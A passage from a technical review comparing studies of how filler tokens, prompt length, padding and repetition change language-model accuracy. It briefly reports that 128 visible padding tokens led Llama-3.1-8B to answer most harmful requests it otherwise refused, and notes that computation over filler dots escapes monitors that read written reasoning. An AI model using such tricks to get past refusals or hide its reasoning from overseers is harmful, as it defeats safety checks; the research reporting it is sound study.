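A loss of 0 means that the filler made no difference, and a loss of 0.7 means that it roughly halved the probability. The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In the last two columns, the prompts are 32,000 tokens long, and the filler in the first two rows is random numbers.

| Condition | Accuracy | Median loss | Probability, relative to the short prompt |
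|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 96–99% at 32,000 tokens | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| Masked | 48–54% at 32,000 tokens | 1.20 | 30% |
| Competing | 11–21% from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | 4.76 | Under 1% |

The accuracy ranges for neutral and masked filler cover all three kinds of neutral text. Masking the filler cut the model's accuracy by nearly half, but the same filler barely lowered accuracy when it was visible. Accuracy could miss a small length effect because the model is right nearly every time on this easy task, but the probability of the correct code barely changed either.

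Masking has this effect because of the position numbers. Suppose the evidence ends at position 120 and 30,000 tokens of filler follow. If the filler is visible, the first token of the question has a visible token one position before it, as in ordinary training text. If the filler is masked, the nearest visible token before it is 30,001 positions back. Such gaps are rare in training, so the model has had little chance to learn to handle them.

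In the MMLU test, Liu masked the filler by deleting it and raising the later position numbers by its length, and checked on one model that this gives the same result as hiding it. A masked prompt therefore has the same visible tokens as the bare prompt and differs only in its position numbers, so any loss must come from the numbering. Du and colleagues also link their losses to positions that are unusual in training, so they and Liu largely agree about the mechanism, but they disagree about whether such a loss counts as an effect of length. Liu has the stronger argument for retrieval tasks, because a real long prompt has text in those positions, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost no accuracy when they contained text.

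Du and colleagues' masked result is still reproducible, and it isn't peculiar to their two models. Liu repeated the MMLU experiment on 1,000 questions, with 30,000 masked tokens between each question and its options, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 11 and 18 points. But the harm from masking varies a lot between models. On the retrieval task, the smallest Qwen model lost only 0.1 to 0.4.

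#### Whitespace is not neutral

Liu also compared the fillers on MMLU, where the model has to answer an exam question instead of looking up a code. With 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored as follows:

| Filler | Accuracy | Change from bare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% | −1.6 |
| Masked | 53.9% | −5.2 |
| Visible whitespace | 36.0% | −23.1 |

All three fillers have the same length, but the "length effect" of 4,096 tokens ranges from −1.6 to −23.1 points depending on the filler. The loss with neutral text could easily be chance, while the loss with whitespace is very large. Whitespace did not cause such a large loss at 2,048 tokens. Du and colleagues chose whitespace because it carries little information and so should distract least, but thousands of spaces in a row are also very unusual text. Their whitespace results may therefore reflect the prompt's strangeness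 as much as its length.

The remaining filler is essays, which are ordinary visible prose. With 7,500 tokens of essays, Llama-3.1-8B lost 21.4 points on MMLU, far more than Qwen2.5-1.5B lost with 4,096 tokens of neutral text. The two experiments used different models, lengths and fillers, so it's hard to say which difference matters. Unlike random numbers, essays contain arguments and claims that might draw a model's attention. Liu didn't test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so we can't tell whether neutral text would start to lower accuracy at 7,500 or 30,000.

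An obvious missing test is to put the essays first and the intact problem after them. Du and colleagues did this only with whitespace instead of essays. Levy and colleagues found that accuracy still fell when the evidence came at the end, but their models were from 2023.

### When the prompt contradicts itself

Accuracy fell most in Liu's competing condition. But Liu drew the objects at random from a short list, so some competing sentences name the same object as the question and give it a different code. For example, a prompt might state that the river's code is 4821 and later that it is 7350.

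These contradictions account for nearly all of the decline in performance. On prompts of up to 2,048 tokens with no contradictions, the five models lost 0.02 to 0.34 on average and scored 97% to 100%. On those with at least one contradiction, they lost 1.38 to 3.24 and scored 25% to 52%. The loss also grew with the number of contradictions at a fixed length. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, it was 0.03 with no contradictions, 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two and 3.45 with six or more.

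When the prompt contains rival codes, though, the question has no single right answer, because nothing marks 4821 as the true one. A model guessing at random would be right half the time with one rival code and a quarter of the time with three, which is close to the measured 25% to 52%. At 32,768 tokens, the prompts contain about 50 contradicting codes on average, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time. The low scores therefore show that the prompt had become ambiguous, which is a different problem from a model losing track of the evidence.

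Sentences that resembled the evidence without contradicting it did much less harm than contradictions. Liu separately inserted up to five codes for other objects, and the number of codes explained at most 0.3% of the variation in the loss. In short prompts, for this task, similar text therefore does little more harm than neutral text, and only contradiction does substantial harm. These data can't show whether that holds in longer prompts, because every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contains at least one contradiction.

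The result may also not generalize, because it comes from one artificial task and five models with at most 3 billion parameters. Liu tested neutral filler up to 32,000 tokens on only one of those models. OLMo-2-1B already scored only 91% with neutral filler at 2,048 tokens.

### How much attention the evidence keeps

Liu's explanation for these results is that the rest of the prompt competes with the evidence for attention. A model computes a score for each earlier token and turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function. If s* is the score of the evidence and sⱼ the score of another token j, the evidence gets the share

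a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

The exponentials make high scores count far more than low ones. Suppose the evidence scores 10 and each filler token scores 0. The evidence then receives 96% of the attention when there are 1,000 filler tokens and 42% when there are 30,000. Every added token lowers the evidence's share, but a single rival that also scores 10 would reduce it to 50% on its own, the same effect as about 22,000 filler tokens.

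To measure a*, Liu chose the eight attention heads that attend most to the evidence in the short prompt and averaged the share of attention these heads give the evidence from the last token of the question. The evidence got 51% to 77% of the attention in the short prompts, depending on the model, and 17% to 31% in prompts with competing text.

Liu then compared how well attention and length predict the loss, using R², the share of the variation in the loss that a straight-line fit accounts for.

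| Prompts | log(1/a*) | log length |
|---|---|---|
| 512 to 2,048 tokens, five models | 35–58% | 2–8% |
| 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 2% |
| 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.2-3B | 33% | 3% |

The first row covers 126,473 trials. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stays near zero until the evidence's share falls to about 35%, then rises steeply below that.

The comparison favors attention partly because of how Liu designed the trials. In the first row, length takes only three values, while the surrounding text ranges from random numbers to contradictions. Prompts with less varied content and more varied lengths would have made length look more important. Among prompts without contradictions, attention accounts for only 2% to 10% of the variation, so it mostly reflects whether the prompt contains a rival answer.

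The correlation also does not show that lost attention causes the errors, as Liu acknowledges. A model that is about to give the wrong code will naturally attend to the wrong code. Testing the causal claim would require changing the attention and checking whether the answers change.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, tried a simple version of this. They divided all of Llama-3.1-8B's attention scores by 0.9, which gives more weight to the highest-scoring tokens and should favor the evidence. Accuracy fell at every mixture of filler they tried. The test isn't decisive, because the change affected the whole model, which had never trained with it, but it shows that sharper attention isn't enough to undo the damage. Kukreja and colleagues' remedy of blocking selected heads worked better and is closer to the kind of intervention that Liu's account requires.

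### Competing passages at a fixed length

Other studies avoid outright contradictions by using real passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer. Systems that search documents before answering often retrieve such passages.

In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models questions about Wikipedia-style passages. Each prompt held one passage with the answer and 19 without it, all about 50 words long. In one condition, the 19 were those that a keyword search ranked highest for the question. In the other, the researchers kept four and replaced 15 with passages from far down the ranking. The table gives the share of answers that matched the reference exactly.

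| Model | Right passage only | 19 competing passages | 4 competing and 15 distant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

Replacing all but four of the competing passages with distant ones helped, so content matters at a fixed length. Qwen's gain could be chance on this measure, but it was clearer on two more lenient measures. With 80-word passages, Qwen gained nothing in exact matches. The researchers rightly present the gains as evidence of competition, but the gains recovered only a fifth of Phi-2's loss and less than a sixth of Qwen's. Most of the loss remained, even though the prompts were only about 1,500 tokens long. Some of the remaining loss surely comes from the four competing passages, and a condition with 19 distant passages would have shown how much.

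*MUDDLE* (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer model. gpt-5-mini scored about the same with random documents as with no distracting documents, while documents on the right topic, matched in length, lowered its score more. The difference was small and varied between models, and the paper presents it only as an indication.

Hong and colleagues found similar evidence in larger models. In one test, the models had to find the best writing advice from a college classmate, which was to write every week. Adding a sentence about a college professor's advice to write every day lowered accuracy, and adding three more similar sentences lowered it further. The Claude models tended to state that they couldn't find an answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. The researchers also shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, keeping its topic and length the same, and this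 consistently affected the results in a way that token count can't explain.

#### The first tenth does most of the damage

Gao and colleagues varied the share of competing passages in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used four sets of factual questions and hid the passage with the answer among others of about the same size. The other passages were of three kinds: keyword search results for the question, random Wikipedia passages, and repetitions of a few sentences about green grass and blue sky. A language model removed any competing passage that contained the answer.

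The first competing passages lowered accuracy the most. With Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens, accuracy on Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) was 87.0% with only the repeated sentences. Replacing a tenth of those sentences with competing passages lowered it to 72.5%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 62.0%, so the first tenth caused 58% of the total loss.

The attention formula predicts a curve of this shape. If p is the share of competing passages, the right passage gets

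1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

of the attention, where a is what the filler would add if it were all harmless, b what it would add if it all competed, and c comes from the question and instructions. In the heads that find relevant text, Gao and colleagues estimated that one competing token weighs as much as about 340 tokens of the repeated sentences. At that ratio, a prompt in which a tenth of the filler competes is already almost as bad as one in which all of it does. But the formula would also have the right passage lose about 97% of its attention with the first tenth, and accuracy fell by only 14.5 points. The attention share explains the shape of the curve better than its size.

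Gao and colleagues then asked whether removing passages helps because it removes competition or because it shortens the prompt. They cut prompts from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping the share of competing passages constant, and accuracy rose by similar amounts whether that share was 20%, 50% or 80%. They conclude that the shorter length causes the gain. However, shortening the prompt while keeping that share constant also reduces the number of competing passages, so the experiment changes length and competition together. In their formula, a and b are both proportional to the number of filler tokens, so attention to the right passage depends on how many competing tokens there are.

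In another, more convincing test, they started with about 26,000 tokens of competing passages among 105,000 tokens of random Wikipedia text. When they removed only the random text, accuracy rose. Either the length itself lowered accuracy or the random text was also a distraction.

### The same filler in small and large models

The results most relevant to the dispute are in Gao and colleagues' appendix, from tests without competing passages. These tests used real questions, visible filler and far longer inputs than Liu's. The table shows accuracy at 4,000 and 128,000 tokens for Natural Questions and for HotpotQA, whose questions need two facts.

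| Model | Natural Questions, repeated sentences | Natural Questions, random Wikipedia | HotpotQA, repeated sentences | HotpotQA, random Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.0 → 55.5 | 75.0 → 30.5 | 64.5 → 51.0 | 53.5 → 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5 → 68.0 | 78.5 → 44.5 | 75.5 → 68.5 | 71.0 → 24.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 → 87.0 | 88.5 → 82.5 | 86.5 → 70.0 | 80.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.0 → 91.5 | 94.0 → 91.5 | 88.5 → 90.0 | 85.0 → 69.0 |

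Each figure comes from 200 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. But the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, clearly got worse as the same dull sentences were repeated more times. At 32,000 tokens, which is within Liu's range of lengths, it had already lost between 6 and 16.5 points on each of the four question sets. So added length can lower a small model's accuracy, at least when the task is harder than looking up a code.

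Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest of the four models, lost almost no accuracy on any of the four sets when the added text was repeated sentences. On HotpotQA, which requires combining two facts, it scored slightly higher with 128,000 tokens of this text than with 4,000, but it lost 16 points with random Wikipedia text of the same length. For this model, the extra length did no measurable harm by itself.

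Zhang and colleagues found a similar result with neutral prose. Moving the problem from the end to the middle had little effect on three large models but affected the small Qwen2.5-7B much more. Their test kept each problem in one piece, so it was easier in that respect than a test that separates a question from its options.

Du and colleagues' title is too strong as a general claim, since their closed models lost little accuracy and their clearest losses come from two small models given unusual fillers. Liu's title is also too strong. Some small models do lose accuracy with long stretches of harmless text, and the loss attributed to competition comes mostly from contradiction. It remains unclear whether length alone harms reasoning over long prompts, because neither paper compared neutral visible text, whitespace and masked filler at 30,000 tokens on exam questions or math problems, using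 a model that retrieves reliably.

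## Filler between the question and the answer

In most of the long-prompt experiments, the filler came before the question or between the question and its evidence. When filler comes after the complete question, however, the model can use the whole question while it processes the added tokens. Researchers have used such filler as a control, assuming it has no effect. That was roughly true of older models, but some recent large models answer certain questions much better with a row of dots before the answer.

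### Sending the prompt twice

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested the effect of sending the whole prompt twice in a row, using periods as a control. They tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on seven benchmarks. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks both with the question first and with the options first, for a total of 70 combinations of model and test.

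When the models had to answer without written reasoning, the second copy significantly raised accuracy in 47 of the 70 combinations and never significantly lowered it. Chance can't explain that many gains, even though the significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1 on McNemar's test). If repetition had no effect, only about seven of the 70 results would be significant, and some of those would be losses.

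A second copy helps because each token can use information only from the tokens before it. When the options come first in the question about Ana's library book, the model processes "(B) 10 April" before it reaches the borrowing date or the length of the loan, so it can't yet relate the option to them. In the second copy, the same option follows a complete version of the question, so the model can use both facts. Consistent with this explanation, the gains were larger with the options first than with the question first.

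Leviathan and colleagues also designed two tasks to exploit the effect. In one, the model reads a list of 50 names and then must give the 25th. With a single copy of the prompt, it processes the whole list before it reads which name to give. Adding a second copy raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%.

When models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference, with 5 significant gains and 1 loss in 28 tests. The researchers had expected this because written reasoning often begins by restating parts of the question, which already gives the model a partial second copy.

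#### The periods as a control

Repeating a prompt also doubles its length. To check whether any extra text would have the same effect, Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompts with periods to the length of the repeated version. The padding didn't improve accuracy, so they attribute the gains to the repetition itself.

They are probably right, but the control isn't well matched. The padded prompt also contains an instruction to ignore the periods, which "are irrelevant", and to answer the question above. The repeated prompt has no such instruction, and the instruction could help or harm. The periods also separate the question from the answer, whereas the second copy puts the question right before the answer.

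The paper doesn't specify whether "the same length" means characters or tokens. The difference can be large for periods, since many tokenizers encode a run of them as a single token. Suppose a question has 400 characters and 100 tokens, and the tokenizer encodes 16 periods as one token. Then 400 periods add only 25 tokens, while a second copy of the question adds 100.

#### Repeating only some of the tokens

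Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, ran a better control while trying to make repetition cheaper. A second copy doubles the memory needed to store the model's work on the prompt and quadruples the computation for attention. PARTREP appends only about 15% of the prompt's tokens, after a line asking the model to pay attention to them. It aims to repeat the tokens that were hardest to predict from the preceding text. The measure is the negative log-likelihood,

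NLL(tᵢ) = −log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gave to token tᵢ after reading the tokens before it. In "Ana borrows a library book on 20 March for 21 days", "book" is easy to guess after "library" but "21" isn't, so PARTREP would be more likely to repeat "21". Computing these values exactly would take a full extra pass through the model, so a small trained network estimates them partway through the first pass.

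Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 66.9% with the bare prompt, 68.5% with a full second copy and 68.3% with the selected tokens. On ARC-Challenge, Widjaja and colleagues also tried repeating random tokens and the most predictable ones, with the same token budget and introductory line. Both helped much less. These versions control for both length and the added instruction, which the periods did not. However, PARTREP's gain on ARC-Challenge was 1.6 points, or about 19 questions, so it is hard to tell the versions apart.

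In these tests, full repetition also lowered Qwen's accuracy on MMLU from 62.5% to 60.3% and Gemma 4's from 74.0% to 72.9%, while Llama 3.2 gained 0.7 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so Qwen's loss is unlikely to be chance. These models could write up to 1,000 tokens, so they may have reasoned in writing, and Leviathan and colleagues found that repetition helps little when models do that.

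### Dots in place of written reasoning

Researchers have used filler to test why written reasoning helps. Models usually answer hard questions better after writing out the steps, which could be because of what the steps say or because each written token gives the model more computation before it answers. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether the extra computation was enough by replacing the reasoning with periods, and the periods didn't help. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that in this test and a similar one, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than with an immediate answer on common question-answering and math benchmarks. The length effect was about zero, so the benefit of written reasoning in those models came from its content.

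Pfau and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn to use filler. In one task, 3SUM, the model reads a list of short strings of digits and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

A tiny four-layer model with 34 million parameters solved every test problem on lists of 12 three-digit strings when dots came between the list and the answer. Without dots, the same kind of model reached only 66% accuracy, which the paper describes as near-random, even after five times as much training.

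The dots give the model room to check many pairs at once. At one layer, each dot can add a different pair of strings. At the next layer, each dot can look for a third string that brings its sum to zero. The answer position then checks whether any dot found one. A list of 14 strings contains 91 pairs, and the model trained on such lists had 184 dots. When the researchers retrained only its last attention layer to work with fewer dots, it reached 98% accuracy with about 60% of the dots, or slightly more than one per pair.

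#### Why filler adds only parallel computation

A model passes every token through the same fixed stack of layers. At each layer, the calculation for a token can use the results for earlier tokens from the layer below. Adding filler dots therefore lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how long a chain of calculations can be when each step needs the result of the last.

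Written reasoning gets around this limit because each intermediate result the model writes down becomes a new token, which enters at the first layer and can start another chain. A filler dot can't carry a result back to the first layer because it is the same whatever the model has computed.

In complexity theory terms, a transformer (the type of model discussed here) that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains highly parallel problems. Pfau and colleagues explain that this limit holds even if the number of filler tokens grows polynomially with the length of the input. For example, if a standard conjecture is true, tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps is outside TC⁰, so adding dots can't make it solvable, though writing out enough steps can. Filler probably does let transformers solve more of the problems within TC⁰, and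 3SUM appears to be one of them.

Learning to use the dots was difficult. On lists of 14 strings, a model trained only on examples with dots stayed at about 71%, no better than a model without them. The models that succeeded were also trained on written solutions that listed the sums of all the pairs. Training on written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones failed to teach models to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Human reasoning mostly proceeds in dependent steps like these, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

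### Large models that benefit from dots

Later models benefited from filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, credit Ryan Greenblatt with finding this in commercial models. They report that counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts.

Brauer and colleagues studied two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Each prompt had a question, a line of filler such as ". . . . .", and the word "Answer:". The model had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Five demonstrations with the same filler preceded the question, and the instructions gave the number of filler tokens that would follow it. The table compares accuracy with and without filler.

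| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → about 72% | |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21; what is 2cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

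(The systems also contain variables that the question doesn't need, and Kimi K2 had an easier version.)

Most of these gains are much too large to be chance, since each task had between 637 and 1,500 questions. The smallest is DeepSeek V3's gain of 3 points on two-fact addition. With counting as filler, 135 of its 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right, and the paper's p-value of about 0.0005 on McNemar's test implies that roughly 80 changed from right to wrong. About one answer in seven therefore changed between right and wrong, although the net gain was only three or four points.

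Filler helps some large models more than others. It raised Qwen 3 480B's accuracy from 43% to 47% on the letter task but did not improve it on addition. Kimi K2.5 is trained to reason in writing. When the researchers suppressed that reasoning, filler raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on the equations. When they asked Kimi to write the filler itself, it did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% when it counted to 25.

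#### Type, amount and place of the filler

Dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains on one-fact addition. When Brauer and colleagues scrambled the numbers or letters, accuracy leveled off about 10 points lower, though apparently still above the score without filler. Scrambling changes only the order of the symbols, so token count can't explain the 10-point drop. The researchers conclude that the choice of symbols hardly matters as long as the sequence isn't disruptive.

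Filler length was measured in symbols, and a number such as "5" took two tokens while a dot took one, so the similar results for dots and counting don't come from equal token counts. More filler helped up to a point, then the gains leveled off and later shrank.

Filler raised accuracy on these tasks only when it came after the question. The same kinds of filler before the question gave no gain, so extra tokens alone don't explain the improvement. This fits the left-to-right explanation of repetition, since the model can't work on a question while processing a dot that comes before it.

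The large gain on equations is compatible with the claim that filler adds only parallel computation. In the example, the model has to double 50, subtract 21, double the result and subtract 29, and each step needs the one before. Four steps are few for DeepSeek V3, which has 61 layers and solved 31% of these problems without filler, so the dots don't need to make a longer chain possible. With dots, the intermediate values appeared at the same relative depths as without them, but spread over many positions, which may give the model more chances to find the right variables and carry out each step.

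#### Swapping the dots between questions

The gains alone don't show whether the model uses information stored at the dots, so Brauer and colleagues swapped that information between questions. For each token in a prompt, the software stores a set of numbers that the model uses, through attention, when it processes later tokens. The researchers ran pairs of questions, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128) and the atomic number of carbon plus 93 (99). They then copied the stored numbers for the dots from the first question into the second and let the model answer the second.

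With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of the pairs. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th. The swap changed the model's answer in 35% of the pairs but produced the other question's answer in only 6%, so most of the changes were to some other number.

A further test makes it unlikely that copying numbers into the middle of the computation just disturbed it in some general way. In two-fact addition, the researchers identified the 12 positions, out of 53, where the first fact was easiest to read from the model's internal state. Swapping only those 12 produced 93% of the rise in rank that came from swapping all 53. Swapping the other 41 had little effect.

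The swaps establish that the model relies on the dots when they are there, but not that it needs them. At one middle layer of DeepSeek V3, the answer position gave up to 15.8% of its attention to the question without filler. With filler, this fell to 3–4%, and the dots received 13–18%. A model that redirects its attention like this would depend on the dots even on a task where they brought no gain, so the evidence for a benefit comes from the accuracy scores. (Both Pfau and Brauer and their colleagues warn that anyone who monitors a model by reading its written reasoning would miss work done over dots.)

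### Filler before the question

Two other studies put filler before the question and did find effects, but in opposite directions. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, inserted a row of slashes between the system prompt (the general instructions) and a math problem. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, averaging five runs for each. All six scored higher with the slashes, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500 and 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024.

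Twelve gains out of twelve would be very unlikely if the slashes did nothing and the researchers had fixed the number of slashes in advance. But in a comparison of slashes with question marks, they tried several lengths and reported the best for each. Choosing the best length would produce apparent gains even from useless filler. Suppose ten lengths all leave the true accuracy unchanged, and the measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the ten will average about 1.5 points above the true value, which is more than the average gain of 1.3 points on MATH-500 in the main results.

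The scores without filler also vary between the paper's tables. Llama-3.1-8B scores 41.8% on MATH-500 in one table, 43.0% in another and 35.4% in a third, a spread larger than any reported gain on that benchmark. On AIME 2024, a gain of 5.2 points is about one and a half problems out of 30. Some of the gains may be real, but they are much less certain than those in *Reading Between the Dots*.

The evidence that filler harms accuracy is stronger. Even at the length that worked best, question marks used as filler lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.6% to 58.2%, although they raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's from 39.6% to 43.4%. The filler's position had larger effects. The table shows MATH-500 scores, apparently for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

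| Place of the slashes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.4% |
| Before the system prompt | 69.6% |
| Between the system prompt and the question | 75.0% |
| At a random point | 51.2% |
| At the end of the input | 0.0% |

When the slashes came at the end of the prompt, the model kept writing slashes. Dots in a similar position helped DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, but those prompts had "Answer:" after the dots and included five demonstrations of what should come next.

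Shi, Wan and colleagues don't claim that the model computes anything over the slashes. In their account, the slashes take a little attention away from the rest of the prompt, and because they are all alike, they all add nearly the same vector to what each later token receives:

new attention output ≈ λ × old attention output + b

where λ is slightly below 1 and b is nearly constant. In the first layer, this shifts some of the model's internal values away from zero, which they believe strengthens the signals for digits and operators. Repeating the word "he" 55 times had a similar effect and also raised accuracy, but a random sentence didn't help, which they attribute to its varied words pushing in many directions. As a test, they shifted the near-zero values directly, without adding any tokens. This mostly raised scores on reasoning tasks by a few points, but it also worked only with certain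 settings, so the same caution about choosing the best result applies.

#### Padding tokens that the model can attend to

*Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) studied padding tokens. When software processes several prompts together, it adds these tokens to the shorter prompts so that all are equally long. The software should hide the tokens from the model, but programming errors sometimes leave them visible. The researchers imitated these errors by putting up to 128 visible padding tokens before the prompts they gave to ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

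Four padding tokens badly lowered the quality of answers from both Llama 2 models and Qwen-1.8B. With eight, Llama-2-7B gave an empty response to "Are you a human?", and with 16 it wrote fragments of words and strings of zeros. The newer Llama models lost much less quality, and the Gemma models lost almost none. The quality scores measure similarity to reference answers, so they don't directly measure correctness.

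Four tokens are too few for length to be the cause. Models normally train with these tokens hidden, so they have had no chance to learn how to handle visible ones. As with the whitespace in Liu's experiment, the strangeness of the filler seems to matter more than the amount.

Padding can change a model's answers even when the model still writes fluently. Llama-3.1-8B read about a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab, and had to say who was uncomfortable with the phone. The text doesn't specify, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The model chose the grandfather with no padding, answered correctly with one or two padding tokens, chose the grandfather again with four and eight, and chose the grandson with 16. Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs. The change was clearer for harmful requests, most of which the same model refused with fewer than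 32 padding tokens, but with 128 it produced harmful responses to 77.5% of them.

### Why dots help in one experiment and not in another

The sharpest contrast is between Leviathan and colleagues, who found no gain from putting periods after the question, and Brauer and colleagues, who found one. Both had a model named DeepSeek V3 answer without written reasoning, but their prompts differed in several ways.

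| | *Prompt Repetition* | *Reading Between the Dots* |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt tells the model | To ignore the periods | That filler will come before the answer |
| Demonstrations | None | Five, each with filler |
| Amount of filler | As long as the prompt | Five to several hundred symbols |
| Tasks | Exam questions, math problems, lists of names | Short questions with one or more hidden steps |

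The tasks probably explain part of the difference, because a science question that depends on recalling one fact leaves the model little to compute while it processes the dots. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because Leviathan and colleagues also used GSM8K and MATH, whose problems require many intermediate steps.

The demonstrations seem a more likely cause. They show the model that a row of dots is followed by an answer with no explanation, which makes the filler an expected part of the format. They may also teach the model to work on the question while it processes the dots. And they add more filler, since a prompt with 100 dots after the question has another 500 in its demonstrations. Putting dots only in the final question, and then only in the demonstrations, would help separate these possibilities.

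The instruction to ignore the periods might also discourage the model from using them. The number of tokens could differ greatly if a tokenizer merges a run of periods. The two groups may also have tested different versions of DeepSeek V3. Leviathan and colleagues ran their tests in February and March 2025, while the copy that Brauer and colleagues ran on their own machines dates from late March.

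The failure of dots before the question is easier to reconcile with the reported gains from slashes in that position. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had to answer at once, so filler could help them only by allowing more computation on the question, which is impossible before the question appears. The smaller models in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* wrote out solutions, so a slight shift in their internal state could change the steps they wrote, for better or worse, without any computation over the slashes. If the gains from slashes are real, they need a different explanation from the gains with dots.

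These results also make the benefit of prompt repetition harder to explain. Repeating the question lets every token in the second copy use the whole question, but it also gives the model extra positions after the question, as dots do. Some of the benefit for DeepSeek V3 could therefore come from extra computation. Periods did not produce the same benefit, but this is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because the effect of dots varies so much with the surrounding prompt.

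Dots are a risky control for any model that can use them to answer better. Suppose that adding a hint after the equations in Brauer and colleagues' test raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 55% (an invented figure). That would be a gain of 24 points over the bare prompt. But dots raise accuracy to 61%, so measured against them, the hint's content effect would be −6 points. The hint's advice could still be good, because the dots also help the model.

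## Random text in place of worked examples

Demonstrations usually raise accuracy, but sometimes they don't help. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, asks why. One explanation, which he calls the distortion hypothesis, is that demonstrations shift the model's hidden state away from the one that leads to the right answer, so larger shifts should do more harm. His prompts with demonstrations were five to eight times as long as those without, so he used random text of the same length to estimate how much of the shift comes from length alone.

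Ovcharov tested 12 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on two tasks in Ukrainian, each with seven possible answers. The models sorted 204 news texts by topic and predicted the outcomes of 196 court cases. Two models gave answers in the wrong format, so he compared accuracy across the other ten. Worked examples raised their accuracy by an average of 24 points on news but only 3.4 on court cases. He had cut each legal example to 300 characters, which may have made them less useful.

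Only Llama 3.3 70B did worse with demonstrations on both tasks, getting five fewer answers right on news and two fewer on court cases. Qwen3 14B got one fewer right on court cases. None of these losses is statistically significant, so the paper's results contain hardly any degradation to explain. They're more informative about why demonstrations help some models much more than others.

### Content delta

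Ovcharov compares hidden states at the position where the model is about to give its answer. Let h₀ be the state with no demonstrations, h_demo the state with demonstrations and h_rand the state with random text. Then

- shift with demonstrations = 1 − cos(h₀, h_demo)
- shift with random text = 1 − cos(h₀, h_rand)
- content delta = shift with demonstrations − shift with random text

The cosine depends only on the angle between two states, so the shift is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Content delta is the shift with demonstrations minus the shift with random text. For Llama 3.3 70B it is 0.319 − 0.252 = 0.067, so the shift with random text is 79% as large as the shift with demonstrations. For Granite 8B it is 0.610 − 0.087 = 0.523, and the shift with random text is 14% as large.

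The table gives the results for news, with the last column calculated from the two shifts.

| Model | Bare accuracy | Gain from demonstrations | Shift, demonstrations | Shift, random text | Content delta | Random text's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 8B | 33.3% | +23.5 | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9% | +47.5 | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 | 45% |
| Falcon3 7B | 28.9% | +29.4 | 0.327 | 0.103 | 0.224 | 31% |
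| Qwen3 8B | 35.8% | +37.3 | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.219 | 33% |
| Nemotron 8B | 51.0% | +26.0 | 0.277 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 23% |
| Nemo 12B | 32.4% | +26.0 | 0.219 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 21% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.0% | +35.0 | 0.201 | 0.033 | 0.168 | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.8% | +14.7 | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.139 | 11% |
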